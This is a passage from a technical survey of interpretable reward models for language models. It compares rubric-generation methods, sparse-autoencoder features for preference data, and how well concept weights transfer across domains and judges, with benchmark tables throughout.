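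Inverse Constitutional AI tests its principles only after pooling them. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a later method, Auto-Rubric, that also checks each set of criteria against the choice it came from. A language model writes criteria for one pair of answers, and a judge uses them to choose between the two. If the judge picks the rejected answer, the language model revises the criteria and tries again, up to ten times. On HelpSteer3, a dataset of human choices, the share of pairs where the judge picked the preferred answer using that pair's own criteria rose from 86.1 to 95.8 per cent over these revisions.

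That increase says little about new pairs, since a model that rewrites a criterion until it explains one choice may end up describing only that choice. Xie and colleagues rely on the next step, compression, to produce a list with wider use. It selects a small set of criteria with different meanings by maximising a quantity called the coding rate:

C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²|R|))

Each column of E is the embedding of one criterion, |R| is the number of criteria selected, and ε is a tolerance, set to 0.5. The determinant is large when the embeddings point in different directions and small when they overlap.

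The coding rate penalises repetition. If every embedding has length 1, a single criterion has a coding rate of 0.80. Adding an unrelated criterion raises the rate to 1.10, while adding an exact copy of the first leaves it at 0.80. If the set holds two unrelated criteria, adding a copy of one of them lowers the rate from 1.10 to 1.07. The algorithm keeps adding the criterion that raises the rate most, and stops when further additions barely raise it. The coding rate measures only variety, so this step does not check whether a criterion predicts choices on pairs other than its own.

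Xie and colleagues processed HelpSteer3 in batches of ten pairs and stopped after 70 pairs, by which point they had about 60 criteria. A language model then grouped these under five headings: factual accuracy, compliance with the user's requirements, clarity, coverage, and faithfulness to the narrative and context. Used alone, each heading identified the right answer in only 59 to 68 per cent of the held-out comparisons, excluding those where it favoured neither answer.

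The next table shows the average accuracy of judges given no list, a list from Inverse Constitutional AI, or the Auto-Rubric list. Accuracy is averaged over four benchmarks (RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench).

| Judge | No list | Inverse Constitutional AI | Auto-Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.84 | 84.45 | 84.60 |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.95 | 85.55 | 84.57 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.47 | 83.54 | 86.26 |
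| GPT-4o | 75.33 | 76.21 | 79.30 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 86.33 | 87.75 | 88.85 |

Both kinds of list helped every judge. The newer method did better with four of the five judges, but its lead with Qwen3-8B was only 0.15 points. With Qwen3-14B, the older method was ahead by about a point.

Xie and colleagues instead emphasise that Qwen3-8B with the Auto-Rubric list scored 80.91 on RewardBench 2, ahead of the 78.20 scored by Skywork-Reward-V2, a dense preference model built on the same network and trained on 26 million pairs. The judge already scored 74.37 without any list, using what it had learned in its own training, so this comparison doesn't show that 70 pairs can replace 26 million. The 70 pairs account for the other 6.5 points. The judge also took a majority vote over ten attempts at each question. A Skywork model built on Llama-3.1-8B scored 86.50, well above both.

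### Support Vector Rubrics: weights and harder comparisons

Neither of these methods produces numerical concept weights. The judge reads the whole list and weights the entries internally, so two of the three parts of a concept-based model, the scorer and the weights, are hidden inside it. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) make the weights explicit again in *Support Vector Rubrics*. They also argue that criteria often fail because they describe good answers in general. Two competent answers will usually both be clear and complete, so those criteria cannot separate them.

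Their method asks a language model for two to six criteria that the chosen answer meets better than the rejected one. A judge then compares any two answers on each criterion. The comparison score z is 1 if only the first answer passes, −1 if only the second does, and 0 if both pass or both fail, plus or minus 0.25 according to which the judge thinks better on that criterion. The lead of answer A over answer B is

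F = Σ αᵢ(x) · wᵢ · zᵢ

where wᵢ is a fixed, nonnegative weight for criterion i, and αᵢ(x) depends on the request x. A small network called the selector sets the α values from the words in the request, and sets most of them to exactly zero.

Suppose a user asks for five book titles. For this request, the product α·w is 0.6 for giving exactly the number of items requested and 0.1 for a friendly tone. Answer A gives five titles curtly, and answer B gives seven warmly, so z is 1.25 on the first criterion and −1.25 on the second. Then F = 0.75 − 0.125 = 0.625, so A wins. If the two products were equal, the criteria would cancel out.

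The name comes from support vector machines, which separate two classes with a boundary that depends only on the examples closest to it. The method likewise focuses on close cases, but its training loss is the Bradley–Terry loss, with F as the difference in scores and an added penalty for selecting near-duplicates. After each round of fitting, it collects the pairs where F is 0.2 or less, which the preference model got wrong or only just right. For each pair, a language model writes another answer that looks plausible but is worse than the chosen answer in some important way. The method then keeps the losing answer that is hardest for the preference model to reject, known as a hard negative. It draws new criteria from these difficult pairs and drops old ones that have little weight, seldom apply and explain few difficult pairs.

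Sun and colleagues ran three rounds on 36,591 pairs from HelpSteer3, after removing examples that overlapped with their test benchmarks. They ended with 1,024 criteria, and the judge applies six of them to each request. Their main test was RubricBench, a set of 1,147 pairs chosen because surface impressions tend to mislead judges. The judge in every row is GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

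| Criteria given to the judge | RubricBench accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.2 |
| Written by the judge for each request | 59.0 |
| Support Vector Rubrics | 82.8 |
| Written by people for each request | 83.1 |

Asking for criteria that separate the two answers, instead of criteria for a good answer, added 9.3 points. Concentrating on close pairs added 5.2, and hard negatives added 3.8. The judge scored 81.5 when it used only the top criterion. The size of the weight cannot affect the verdict when there is only one criterion, so choosing the right first criterion accounts for nearly all of the gain. Giving all six selected criteria equal weight lowered accuracy to 64.3, so the learned weights mainly keep the other five from outweighing the first.

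The selector's choices are hard to explain. Criteria classed under code or science made up fewer than one in a thousand of its selections on RubricBench, although the benchmark includes both subjects and the method scored above 82 per cent on each. The 33 safety criteria made up almost a third of its selections. Some criteria are also too narrow to be useful as concepts. One of the highest-weighted is whether the answer gives the correct formula for hitting exactly two shots out of four.

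Even a long list of criteria can miss something important. When one user asked for help polishing a personal introduction, the method ranked a tidy set of suggestions above the rewritten text the user wanted. Sun and colleagues found that the list had no criterion for whether an answer had done the task. The human-written criteria for that request included one. Each source of criteria was right on about 13 per cent of the pairs where the other was wrong, so the two made many different decisions despite their nearly equal totals.

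### When generated criteria mislead the judge

Many systems skip the search through past choices and have the judge write new criteria for each comparison. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, tested whether this helps. They trained two small judges on 5,000 choices from UltraFeedback and gave each one criteria generated by the model it was built from. With these criteria, average accuracy on the four benchmarks Xie and colleagues used fell from 55.0 to 52.8 per cent for the judge built on Tulu3-8B and rose from 74.7 to 75.6 per cent for the one built on Qwen3-8B.

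Larger judges can also do worse when they write their own criteria. In Sun and colleagues' tests, doing so lowered GPT-OSS-120B's average across RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench from 87.0 to 78.5, although it improved the model's score on RubricBench.

The averages hide large effects in both directions. Kawabata and Sugawara took 300 difficult pairs for which they had both criteria that GPT-5 graded as good and criteria it graded as bad. The Qwen3 judge was right on 61 per cent of the pairs without criteria, 75 per cent with the good ones and 49 per cent with the bad ones. GPT-5 graded partly on how well the criteria separated the chosen answer from the rejected one, so the grading method accounts for some of this gap. The result still shows that the judge follows criteria even when they lead it to the wrong answer.

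Their remedy, also called C2, uses this effect as training data. For each pair, it measures the judge's margin:

m = log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

It then samples 16 sets of criteria and measures the margin again with each. A set counts as helpful if the new margin is positive and larger than the margin without criteria, and as misleading if the new margin is negative and smaller. If the judge starts with a probability of 0.6 on the correct answer, criteria that raise this to 0.8 are helpful and criteria that lower it to 0.3 are misleading. Criteria that lower it to 0.55 are neither, because the judge still picks the correct answer.

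Two models train on the most helpful and most misleading sets of criteria for each pair of answers. The first learns to write criteria like those in the helpful sets. The second learns to classify the criteria it receives as helpful or misleading before it judges the answers. After training, if the second model classifies the criteria as misleading, the system discards them and judges the answers again without any criteria.

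C2 raised the Qwen3 judge's average to 78.5, matching the result with criteria from a model four times its size. It raised the Tulu3 judge's average to 58.3, but the larger model's criteria gave 70.4, so training closed only a small part of the gap. The ability to reject bad criteria mattered most when there were many of them. As the share of bad criteria rose from 10 to 90 per cent, the ordinary Qwen3 judge's accuracy fell from 73 to 52 per cent, while C2's fell from 76 to 70. Leaving the misleading examples out of training reduced accuracy more than removing either trained model. The method uses about two and a half times as many tokens as an ordinary judgement, but it still did better when the ordinary judge got the same token budget for repeated votes.

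C2 writes new criteria for each comparison, so it has no fixed set of concepts or concept weights to transfer to a new domain. Its scores on benchmarks outside UltraFeedback measure how well it writes and checks criteria in general.

### Do the criteria work for another judge?

Several papers call their criteria "transferable" when a different judge can use them. *Rationale Matters* (Qiu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which studies judges of answers about images, gives the clearest definition. Its model writes criteria for a pair of answers, assesses both, and gives a verdict. The criteria are transferable if a second judge, given the same pair and criteria, also picks the correct answer. This tests whether the criteria work for another judge, but not whether they work in a new domain or even on a new pair of answers.

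Training usually rewards such a model only for its verdict, so it can pick a winner first and then write criteria to justify the choice. Qiu and colleagues add a second evaluator, called a proxy, trained on 5,000 examples to follow the criteria it is given. The model gets 1 point if its own verdict is correct and another if the proxy reaches the correct verdict using the model's criteria. It loses a point for each wrong verdict and gets half a point for correct formatting. A correctly formatted response with the right verdict therefore scores 2.5 if the proxy is also right, but only 0.5 if the criteria lead the proxy to the wrong verdict.

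With about 50,000 training examples, the proxy reward raised the model's own accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark of answers about images, from 72.17 to 75.22. On two other benchmarks, it made a difference of 0.34 points and none at all. Qiu and colleagues then passed the criteria to three other evaluators, with these results on VL-RewardBench:

| Second evaluator | With its own criteria | From a model trained without the proxy | From a model trained with the proxy |
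|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.89 | 52.33 | 54.13 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 43.30 | 66.37 | 66.80 |
| UnifiedReward-SFT | 63.56 | 67.84 | 69.86 |

The criteria clearly helped other evaluators, but most of the benefit came without the proxy, which added between 0.4 and 2.0 points. The writer of the criteria has also seen both answers. If only one answer identifies a car as red, the criterion "says that the car is red" points any evaluator to that answer. That criterion would pass the transfer test but be useless for the next picture. We therefore can't tell from a high score on this test whether a criterion is sound and general or just a hint about the winner.

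A list of criteria is harder to get right when it is written before the judge sees the answers and reused across requests. Sun and colleagues froze their criteria, selector and weights, then replaced the judge with four others, ranging from GPT-OSS-20B to Qwen3.5-397B. Average accuracy on RubricBench over all five judges was 80.6 per cent, compared with 57.4 per cent without criteria, so the same concepts and weights still worked when the judge changed.

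Inverse Constitutional AI and Auto-Rubric have no separate weights, so their tests with new judges test only the concept set. The results suggest that a new judge has to be capable enough to apply the list. In the experiment with reversed labels, GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with principles that GPT-4o had used successfully, while Anthropic's Claude models lost only some of the accuracy. The Auto-Rubric list, which Qwen3-32B wrote, raised GPT-4o's score on RewardBench 2 by 6.6 points but raised the weaker Llama-3.1-8B's score by only 1.6.

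### Do they work for other material and other people?

Xie and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a discovered concept set works in new domains. They extracted criteria from general conversations and applied them unchanged to RM-Bench, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. Accuracy rose by 6.6 points on chat, 2.6 on mathematics, 2.1 on code and 2.0 on requests that a model should refuse. It did not change on sensitive requests that a model should answer.

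The list contains nothing specific to mathematics or code, so the judge must interpret each criterion for those domains. In one programming task, it applied the criterion of strict compliance with requirements to a function that returned the wrong type of value. A broad concept set can transfer this way if the judge is already competent in the new domain. But part of the improvement may come from giving the judge any careful instructions. A general prompt written by people for another benchmark, Arena-Hard, produced more than half of the overall gain on RM-Bench. Xie and colleagues also caution that criteria from general chat may miss what matters in specialised fields.

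Sun and colleagues' results on other benchmarks support that caution. Their criteria raised the judge's average across RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench only from 87.0 to 87.2. The judge gained 14.4 points on following precise instructions, but its safety score fell from 91.4 to 82.8 on RewardBench and from 83.3 to 72.4 on RewardBench 2. Few of the choices in HelpSteer3 concern safety, and only 3 per cent of the criteria do. The judge was the same one used in training, so the drop probably comes from the concept set, the selector or the weights. Sun and colleagues attribute it to the shortage of safety criteria, but they did not refit the weights on safety choices, which would have tested whether the weights were the cause.

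A list can transfer as poorly to new people as to a new subject. Findeis and colleagues made separate lists for two Chatbot Arena users, from 9 and 12 choices. Each list helped to reproduce its own user's choices but transferred poorly to the other's. They found the same with two groups in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people from many countries about values and controversial topics. One group's list strongly favoured concise answers, while the other's often favoured more detail. Because they had so little data, they tested each list on the choices it came from. The results therefore show that the lists differ, but not how well either would predict new choices.

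A principle such as "prefer the more concise answer" combines a concept, conciseness, with a direction. When the principle fails for another group, the concept may still be right and only the sign of its weight wrong.

Findeis and colleagues also tested fixed principles on much larger datasets, and the results show how the direction of a single concept can change. For each principle, the table gives the percentage of people's choices it predicted correctly, counting only the choices it applied to. A figure above 50 means people tended to choose the answer with the property, and a figure below 50 means they tended to reject it.

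| Select the answer that is or has ... | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| overly long | 57.1 | 57.7 |
| a numbered list | 62.3 | 71.6 |
| a definite stance without nuance | 57.1 | 49.1 |
| too general and vague | 26.8 | 26.1 |
| more neutral than informative | 40.8 | 58.0 |

The effects of length and vagueness are almost the same in both datasets, but the effect of neutrality reverses. A weight for neutrality learned from Chatbot Arena would have the wrong sign for PRISM. The datasets differ in topics, participants and the models that wrote the answers, so the figures cannot show which difference caused the reversal.

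## Can concepts be found inside a model's own representations?

The methods described so far start with concepts put into words by a developer or by a language model that reads people's choices. A dense preference model may already respond to something like politeness without anyone having named it, but that response is spread over thousands of coordinates that mean little individually. A sparse autoencoder rewrites these coordinates as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any one text. Researchers then try to name each feature from the texts that activate it.

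### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let x be a network's hidden state, a list of d numbers. An encoder converts x into a list z of M feature activations, where M is usually much larger than d. A decoder then tries to rebuild x from z:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction loss ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between the original and the copy. Another version doesn't fix the number of active features. It sets negative values to zero and adds a penalty λ‖z‖₁ to the loss, so every active feature increases the loss. In both versions, each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and the copy is the sum of the active features' directions plus the constant b.

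Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, b is zero, and the autoencoder has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder takes the dot product of the hidden state (1.2, 1.6) with each direction, it gets 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. With K = 1, it keeps only the largest value, 2.0, and the decoder reproduces the state exactly: 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). The other two directions could also reproduce it exactly, but would need two features. Limiting the number of active features therefore favours directions that match patterns the network uses often. Researchers hope that each such pattern has a single meaning.

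However, the loss does not refer to meaning, so researchers have to name the features separately. They usually collect texts that activate a feature strongly and ask a language model what the texts have in common. To check the name, they can ask another model, without access to the activations, whether new texts fit it, then compare the answers with the activations.

### Preferences found in seven datasets

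In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to describe datasets of choices, not the inside of a reward model. An embedding model first turned each answer into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning. They then subtracted one answer's numbers from the other's and trained an autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder has 32 features, and about four are active for each pair of answers. A feature's value can be negative. If a feature stands for emojis, a positive value means the first answer has more of them and a negative value means the second does.

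They trained a separate autoencoder for each of seven datasets: Chatbot Arena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, Reddit (the SHP data), PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code, because text embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is correct.

GPT-5 described each feature after reading five pairs that activated it strongly. GPT-5 mini then judged 300 other pairs using only that description, and the correlation between its judgements and the feature's activations measured how well the description fitted. On average, about 20 of the 32 features had a description that passed a significance test. When the team replaced the autoencoder with principal components, a standard way of summarising data, only about five did.

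Passing the test is only modest evidence that a description fits its feature. The average correlation was 0.33, which means a description accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the feature. GPT-5 mini could answer only "first", "second" or "neither", which limited how high the correlation could be. Movva and colleagues treat the descriptions as a starting point and advise reading pairs across a feature's whole range.

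A separate logistic regression for each feature tested whether people's choices depended on it, holding the difference in length constant. The table shows how much having the feature changes an answer's predicted chance of being chosen.

| Dataset | Description of the feature | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
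| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Some concepts would be hard to guess in advance. PRISM's participants disliked both definitive opinions and refusals to give an opinion, so a single concept such as "neutrality" would miss part of what they wanted.

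Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so the features cannot be compared directly across datasets, but their descriptions can. Movva and colleagues gave a selection of these descriptions to GPT-5 mini, which judged 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. People generally preferred direct answers in all five, but many other preferences changed direction between datasets. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it on HH-RLHF. Chatbot Arena's visitors strongly preferred an informal tone, while the largest effect in PRISM was a dislike of it. A critical stance helped on Reddit but hurt on Community Alignment. A developer who combines these datasets to train one reward model is therefore training it on contradictory choices.

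A dataset can also only show whether people care about a concept if its answers differ on that concept. If every answer takes the same position on tradition, for example, a model can't learn a reliable weight for tradition, however large the dataset is. PRISM and Community Alignment gave participants the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its answers from 21 language models, and they differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment prompted one model for four answers with diverse values, and these differed more in content, such as whether they discussed social justice.

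The result for sustainability shows how an accurate description can still mislead. Three-quarters of Community Alignment's participants placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmental concerns probably doesn't explain it. In the examples, users asked what to wear to a formal event or how to build a website, and the losing answers brought up thrift shops or renewable-powered hosting. People probably rejected these answers because the advice was irrelevant. A preference model that learned a negative weight for sustainability would then make mistakes in domains where users ask about sustainability.

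### Accuracy of the 32 features

Movva and colleagues compared three ways of predicting the choices: a logistic regression on the 32 features, another on the full embedding, and a reward model fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-3B. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Dataset | 32 features | Full embedding | Reward model |
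|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 |

The features recovered 93 per cent of the reward model's improvement over guessing on Chatbot Arena, but only 30 per cent on HH-RLHF. Most of the loss on HH-RLHF came from the embedding rather than the autoencoder, since the full embedding also did badly. One reason may be that these embeddings include the answers but not the request. Adding terms that combine the request and the answers raised the embedding's AUC on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674.

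Other evidence suggests that the features are related to people's reasons. Some participants in Community Alignment wrote down why they preferred an answer. A language model checked 5,000 of these explanations against the four features active for that pair of answers, and judged that at least one feature matched in 60 per cent of cases. The figure was 33 per cent for four inactive features chosen at random.

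Movva and colleagues also compared their autoencoder method with Inverse Constitutional AI, taking each method's top ten concepts for each of five datasets. Of the 50 concepts from each method, 43 from the autoencoders and 28 from Inverse Constitutional AI were statistically significant predictors of people's choices. Inverse Constitutional AI produced broader principles and missed the preference for unsafe answers on Chatbot Arena. When both sets went into one regression, 34 of the autoencoder concepts and 21 of the Inverse Constitutional AI concepts remained significant, so each set contained information that the other lacked.

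### SARM: a reward model with an autoencoder inside

Movva and colleagues' features describe the choices in the data, but a reward model trained on those choices may rely on something else. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* examined a preference model more directly, training autoencoders on the activations of a 7-billion-parameter model to find the features most responsible for its scores. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) went further and used the features to compute the score. Their model, SARM, is trained in two stages.

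In the first stage, they trained an autoencoder on hidden states from halfway through a Llama-3 model as it processed about a billion tokens of web text. They used only the hidden state at the end of each sentence, to capture features of whole statements rather than single words. The autoencoder has 16 times as many features as the hidden state has numbers. For the 8B model, that is 65,536 features, of which 192 are active at a time.

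In the second stage, they discarded the upper half of the network and the decoder, and attached one weight to each feature:

r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

This is the weighted sum used by most concept-based models, with feature activations in place of concept scores. Zhang and colleagues trained the weights and the lower half of the network on about 80,000 preference pairs, using the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, and kept the encoder fixed. Unlike ArmoRM's training, this required no ratings of answers for helpfulness or safety. But the layers below the encoder change in this stage, so a feature may respond to different texts than it did before. It therefore makes sense that they named the features only once this training was done. To do so, they showed GPT-4o the texts that activated each feature, taken from another benchmark, RM-Bench.

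Many of the weights look reasonable. A feature that GPT-4o described as harmful actions and advice has a weight of −0.00088, and one described as calculations and programming has a weight of +0.00080. Some labels match their example texts less well. The texts for a feature labelled "ethical considerations", with a weight of +0.00071, include a warning never to ask for sensitive information by email, but also a routine offer to answer further questions, so an answer might gain points under this label just for ending politely. A feature labelled "derogatory and offensive" was active on a mild joke about three nationalities in a bar, and on advice to live frugally and use aliases.

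Zhang and colleagues also tested whether changing a feature's weight has the expected effect. They used the safety questions in RM-Bench to find the feature most associated with safe answers, multiplied its weight by a constant, and scored the answers in a different benchmark, RewardBench 2. Scores rose clearly for safe answers to safety questions and barely changed for everything else, so the feature kept its association with safety on new material. However, "everything else" combined the unsafe answers to those questions with answers on all other subjects, so a change in the unsafe answers' scores could be hard to see.

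| Model | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 66.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B (dense) | 71.8 |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | 72.3 |
| SARM, 4.3 billion parameters | 73.6 |
| SARM with an autoencoder trained on every token | 71.5 |
| SARM with a randomly initialised encoder | 68.4 |

SARM's score shows that a reward model can pass its computation through a sparse layer and remain competitive with dense models of its generation. It does not show that sparse features improve accuracy, because Zhang and colleagues took the other models' scores from a public leaderboard, and those models differ from SARM in size and training. A dense model built on the same half of the network and trained on the same data would be a fairer comparison. Two smaller versions of SARM, built from a 3B model, scored only 62.5 and 64.2.

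The model with the random encoder still scored 68.4, more than ArmoRM, although the encoder had learned nothing from text before the preference training. The trained layers below it could evidently use almost any set of features. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the features mean anything to a reader, and their names need checking separately.

### SparseRM and the comparison with simple probes

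A developer with little data may prefer to leave the language model unchanged and use an autoencoder that someone else has trained. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this with Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, training on about 1,000 examples per task.

Their method selects features by comparing how often each is active in chosen and rejected answers. A feature active in 40 per cent of chosen answers and 10 per cent of rejected ones has a difference of 0.30 in favour of the chosen answers. They took the 128 features with the largest differences in each direction, 256 in total.

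SparseRM then uses the directions of these features but not their activations. It multiplies the hidden state by each direction and passes the 256 results to a small neural network, which produces the score. In the two-number example above, the autoencoder set the first two features to zero, but SparseRM would still use their multiplied values, 1.2 and 1.6. The network's inputs are therefore no longer sparse, and a name based on the texts that activate a feature may not describe what the multiplied value measures in other texts. The network also mixes its inputs in a hidden layer, so no feature has a single weight that someone could read or change.

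To test whether an autoencoder is worth using, researchers usually compare it with a probe, a simple classifier trained directly on a network's activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) makes this comparison for sparse features in general, and Liu and colleagues make it for preferences. Each row of the table gives the accuracy of a reward model trained on a different input from the same layer of Gemma-2-9B, and the model in the last row is in effect a probe.

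| Input | SafeRLHF (%) | Red-Teaming (%) | TruthfulQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations of the selected features | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Directions of the selected features | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Whole hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

The whole hidden state did as well as the selected directions or slightly better. Surprisingly, random directions did about as well as the activations, the only input in the table that keeps the autoencoder's sparsity. Selecting directions by preference added 1.4 to 2.9 points over random ones. Similarly, Movva and colleagues' full embedding predicted choices at least as well as the 32 features on every dataset.

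Liu and colleagues argue that sparse features are worth using when the data change. They had the language model write new pairs of answers, used each reward model to discard pairs that looked wrongly ordered, and trained the language model on the rest. On the safety data, the language model then scored 79.9 per cent with SparseRM as the filter, 78.7 with the dense reward model and 78.1 with no filter. In the same order, the scores were 60.4, 59.5 and 58.9 on Red-Teaming, and 65.2, 64.9 and 62.0 on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA.

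SparseRM was ahead each time, but by 1.2 points at most. Liu and colleagues picked the best of five rounds of training for each result, which makes such small differences less reliable. The two safety tests used answers from a different source but requests from the same datasets, so they provide little evidence about transfer to a new domain. In the truthfulness test, the questions changed too. Reward models trained on TruthfulQA filtered answers to questions from another dataset, ARC-Challenge, and SparseRM led the dense model by only 0.3 points. A reward model with 256 inputs also has less opportunity to learn accidents of its training data than one that uses a whole hidden state, whatever the inputs mean. Repeating the test with random directions would show whether SparseRM's small advantage comes from the choice of features or only from their number.

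Unlike a probe, an autoencoder can find a property without labelled examples of it. Movva and colleagues had no label for irrelevant advice about sustainability, and would not have known to ask for one. The probe comparisons therefore weaken the case for using sparse features to make predictions, but not the case for using them to discover concepts.

### Cleaning preference data

Discovered features can help identify training data to relabel. Movva and colleagues found that many of the Chatbot Arena pairs with the highest values for the refusal feature involved toxic requests, where one answer refused and users chose the one that complied. They reversed the labels of the top 1,000 such pairs and trained a reward model on the changed data. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Its accuracy on other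 subjects stayed within the margin of error.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, looked for safety features inside reward models. They trained two small ones, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on about 102,000 pairs from two safety datasets. An autoencoder then learned 16,384 features from the activations three-quarters of the way through each network, first on web text and then on the safety data. To find the relevant features, they computed a contrast score for each:

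sᵢ = (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) / (hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ + C)

where hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are the feature's total activation over the chosen and rejected answers, and C is the average of hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ over all features. With C = 10, a feature with totals of 30 and 10 scores 0.40. A feature that was active only once, with totals of 1 and 0, scores 0.09. Without C it would get the maximum score of 1.

Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the features with the strongest contrasts from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, and kept the 32 that got a 5. They compared GPT-4o's ratings with people's on 500 random features. The ratings matched for over 80 per cent of the features and never differed by more than two points. This check shows that the features concern safety, but not what each one detects.

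The description of the top-ranked feature identifies the right subject but suggests the wrong sign for its contrast score. GPT-4o described the feature as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, so a reader would expect it to be more active in the rejected answers. Its score is +0.59, which means it was much more active in the chosen ones. It may respond to any discussion of harmful material, including an explanation of why the assistant won't help.

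To clean the data, Shi and colleagues used the 32 features to give each pair a safety score, which is high when the chosen answer looks much safer than the rejected one. They removed the lowest-scoring pairs and trained new reward models on the rest. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions after removing 4 per cent of the pairs, the amount that worked best.

| Pairs removed | 1B model (%) | 3B model (%) |
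|---|---|---|
| None | 92.30 | 94.86 |
| At random | 92.97 | 94.32 |
| By the reward model's own scores | 92.84 | 94.46 |
| By the 32 safety features | 94.20 | 96.46 |

Accuracy on ordinary chat also rose slightly. These gains are less than two points, and the paper's tables give scores about one point apart for the same 3B model after 8 per cent of the pairs were removed (95.95 and 94.83). Movva and colleagues' much larger improvement came from a dataset with a serious and consistent fault. In both cases a rough description was good enough, because the researchers only needed it to find pairs worth reading, reversing or discarding.

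### Tracing a score back to a feature

Explaining a reward model's decision also requires showing that the feature affected the score and that it measured what its name suggests.

In SARM, each feature's effect on the score is easy to calculate because the features feed directly into a weighted sum. For example, a feature with an activation of 2.0 and a weight of −0.0009 lowers the score by 0.0018. SAFER's features come from three-quarters of the way through the network, so the remaining layers can amplify, cancel or combine them before producing the score. A large difference in a feature's activation between chosen and rejected answers shows that the feature is associated with the choice, but may reveal little about how the network used it.

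In Nadaf's tests with reward-lens, the direct contributions of a reward model's internal components poorly predicted how much the score changed when their activity was swapped. Those components were parts of the network, not sparse features, but the same mismatch could occur wherever further layers lie between a feature and the score. SARM avoids this problem by computing the score directly as a weighted sum of its features. However, half a language model still determines when each feature is active, and the weighted sum does not explain that part of the computation.

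### Whether a named feature is a concept

A concept needs a definition that a person can use to judge an answer. The encoder's weights define a sparse feature in a sense, because they determine its activation on every possible text, but nobody can apply that definition by reading. The description a language model later adds is easy to apply, but it may fit a somewhat different set of texts from those that activate the feature.

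The difference matters most when somebody wants to correct a score. A radiologist can correct a mistaken bone spur prediction in Koh and colleagues' x-ray models, and concept bottleneck reward models allow the same kind of correction, because each concept had a meaning before training began. If SARM's feature for ethical considerations is active on a polite closing line, the error is in the label rather than the encoder, since the feature has always responded to such lines. There is therefore no correct value to enter. An inspector can lower the feature's weight, but that also changes the score of every answer in which the feature was active for a good reason.

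A named feature can become a concept if a judge scores answers using its description instead of its activation. Movva and colleagues did this when they compared datasets, having GPT-5 mini judge the answers from the descriptions, without the autoencoders' activations. Anyone can dispute one of those judgements by reading the two answers. In SARM, the activation sets the score regardless of the description, so its features are better thought of as measurements with provisional labels.

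The same substitution would test a model like SARM. People or a language model would score a sample of answers using the feature descriptions. The developer would then refit the weights to those scores and measure any loss in accuracy, which would estimate how much the original model relied on information that the descriptions leave out.

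## Do concept weights learned in some domains predict preferences in another?

If concept weights transfer to a new domain, a developer can avoid paying people to compare answers there. Few experiments on concept-based models test whether the weights transfer. Calderon and colleagues tested this by fitting weights on seven domains and using them to predict choices in an eighth.

### Finding concepts domain by domain

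The eight domains have 800 pairs of answers each. Five come from Reddit and cover general questions, travel, food, law, and recommendations for books and films. The sixth has software questions from Stack Overflow. The other two are UltraFeedback and PKU, a dataset about safety.

In the six forum domains, the preferred answer is the one with more votes. Calderon and colleagues kept a pair only if the preferred answer had at least 15 votes and at least twice as many as the other, appeared later in the thread, and was of similar length. The last two conditions limit the effects of order and length, since early or long answers can attract votes for reasons other than quality. GPT-4 made the choices in UltraFeedback, so the paper's results for "human" preferences include one domain of machine preferences.

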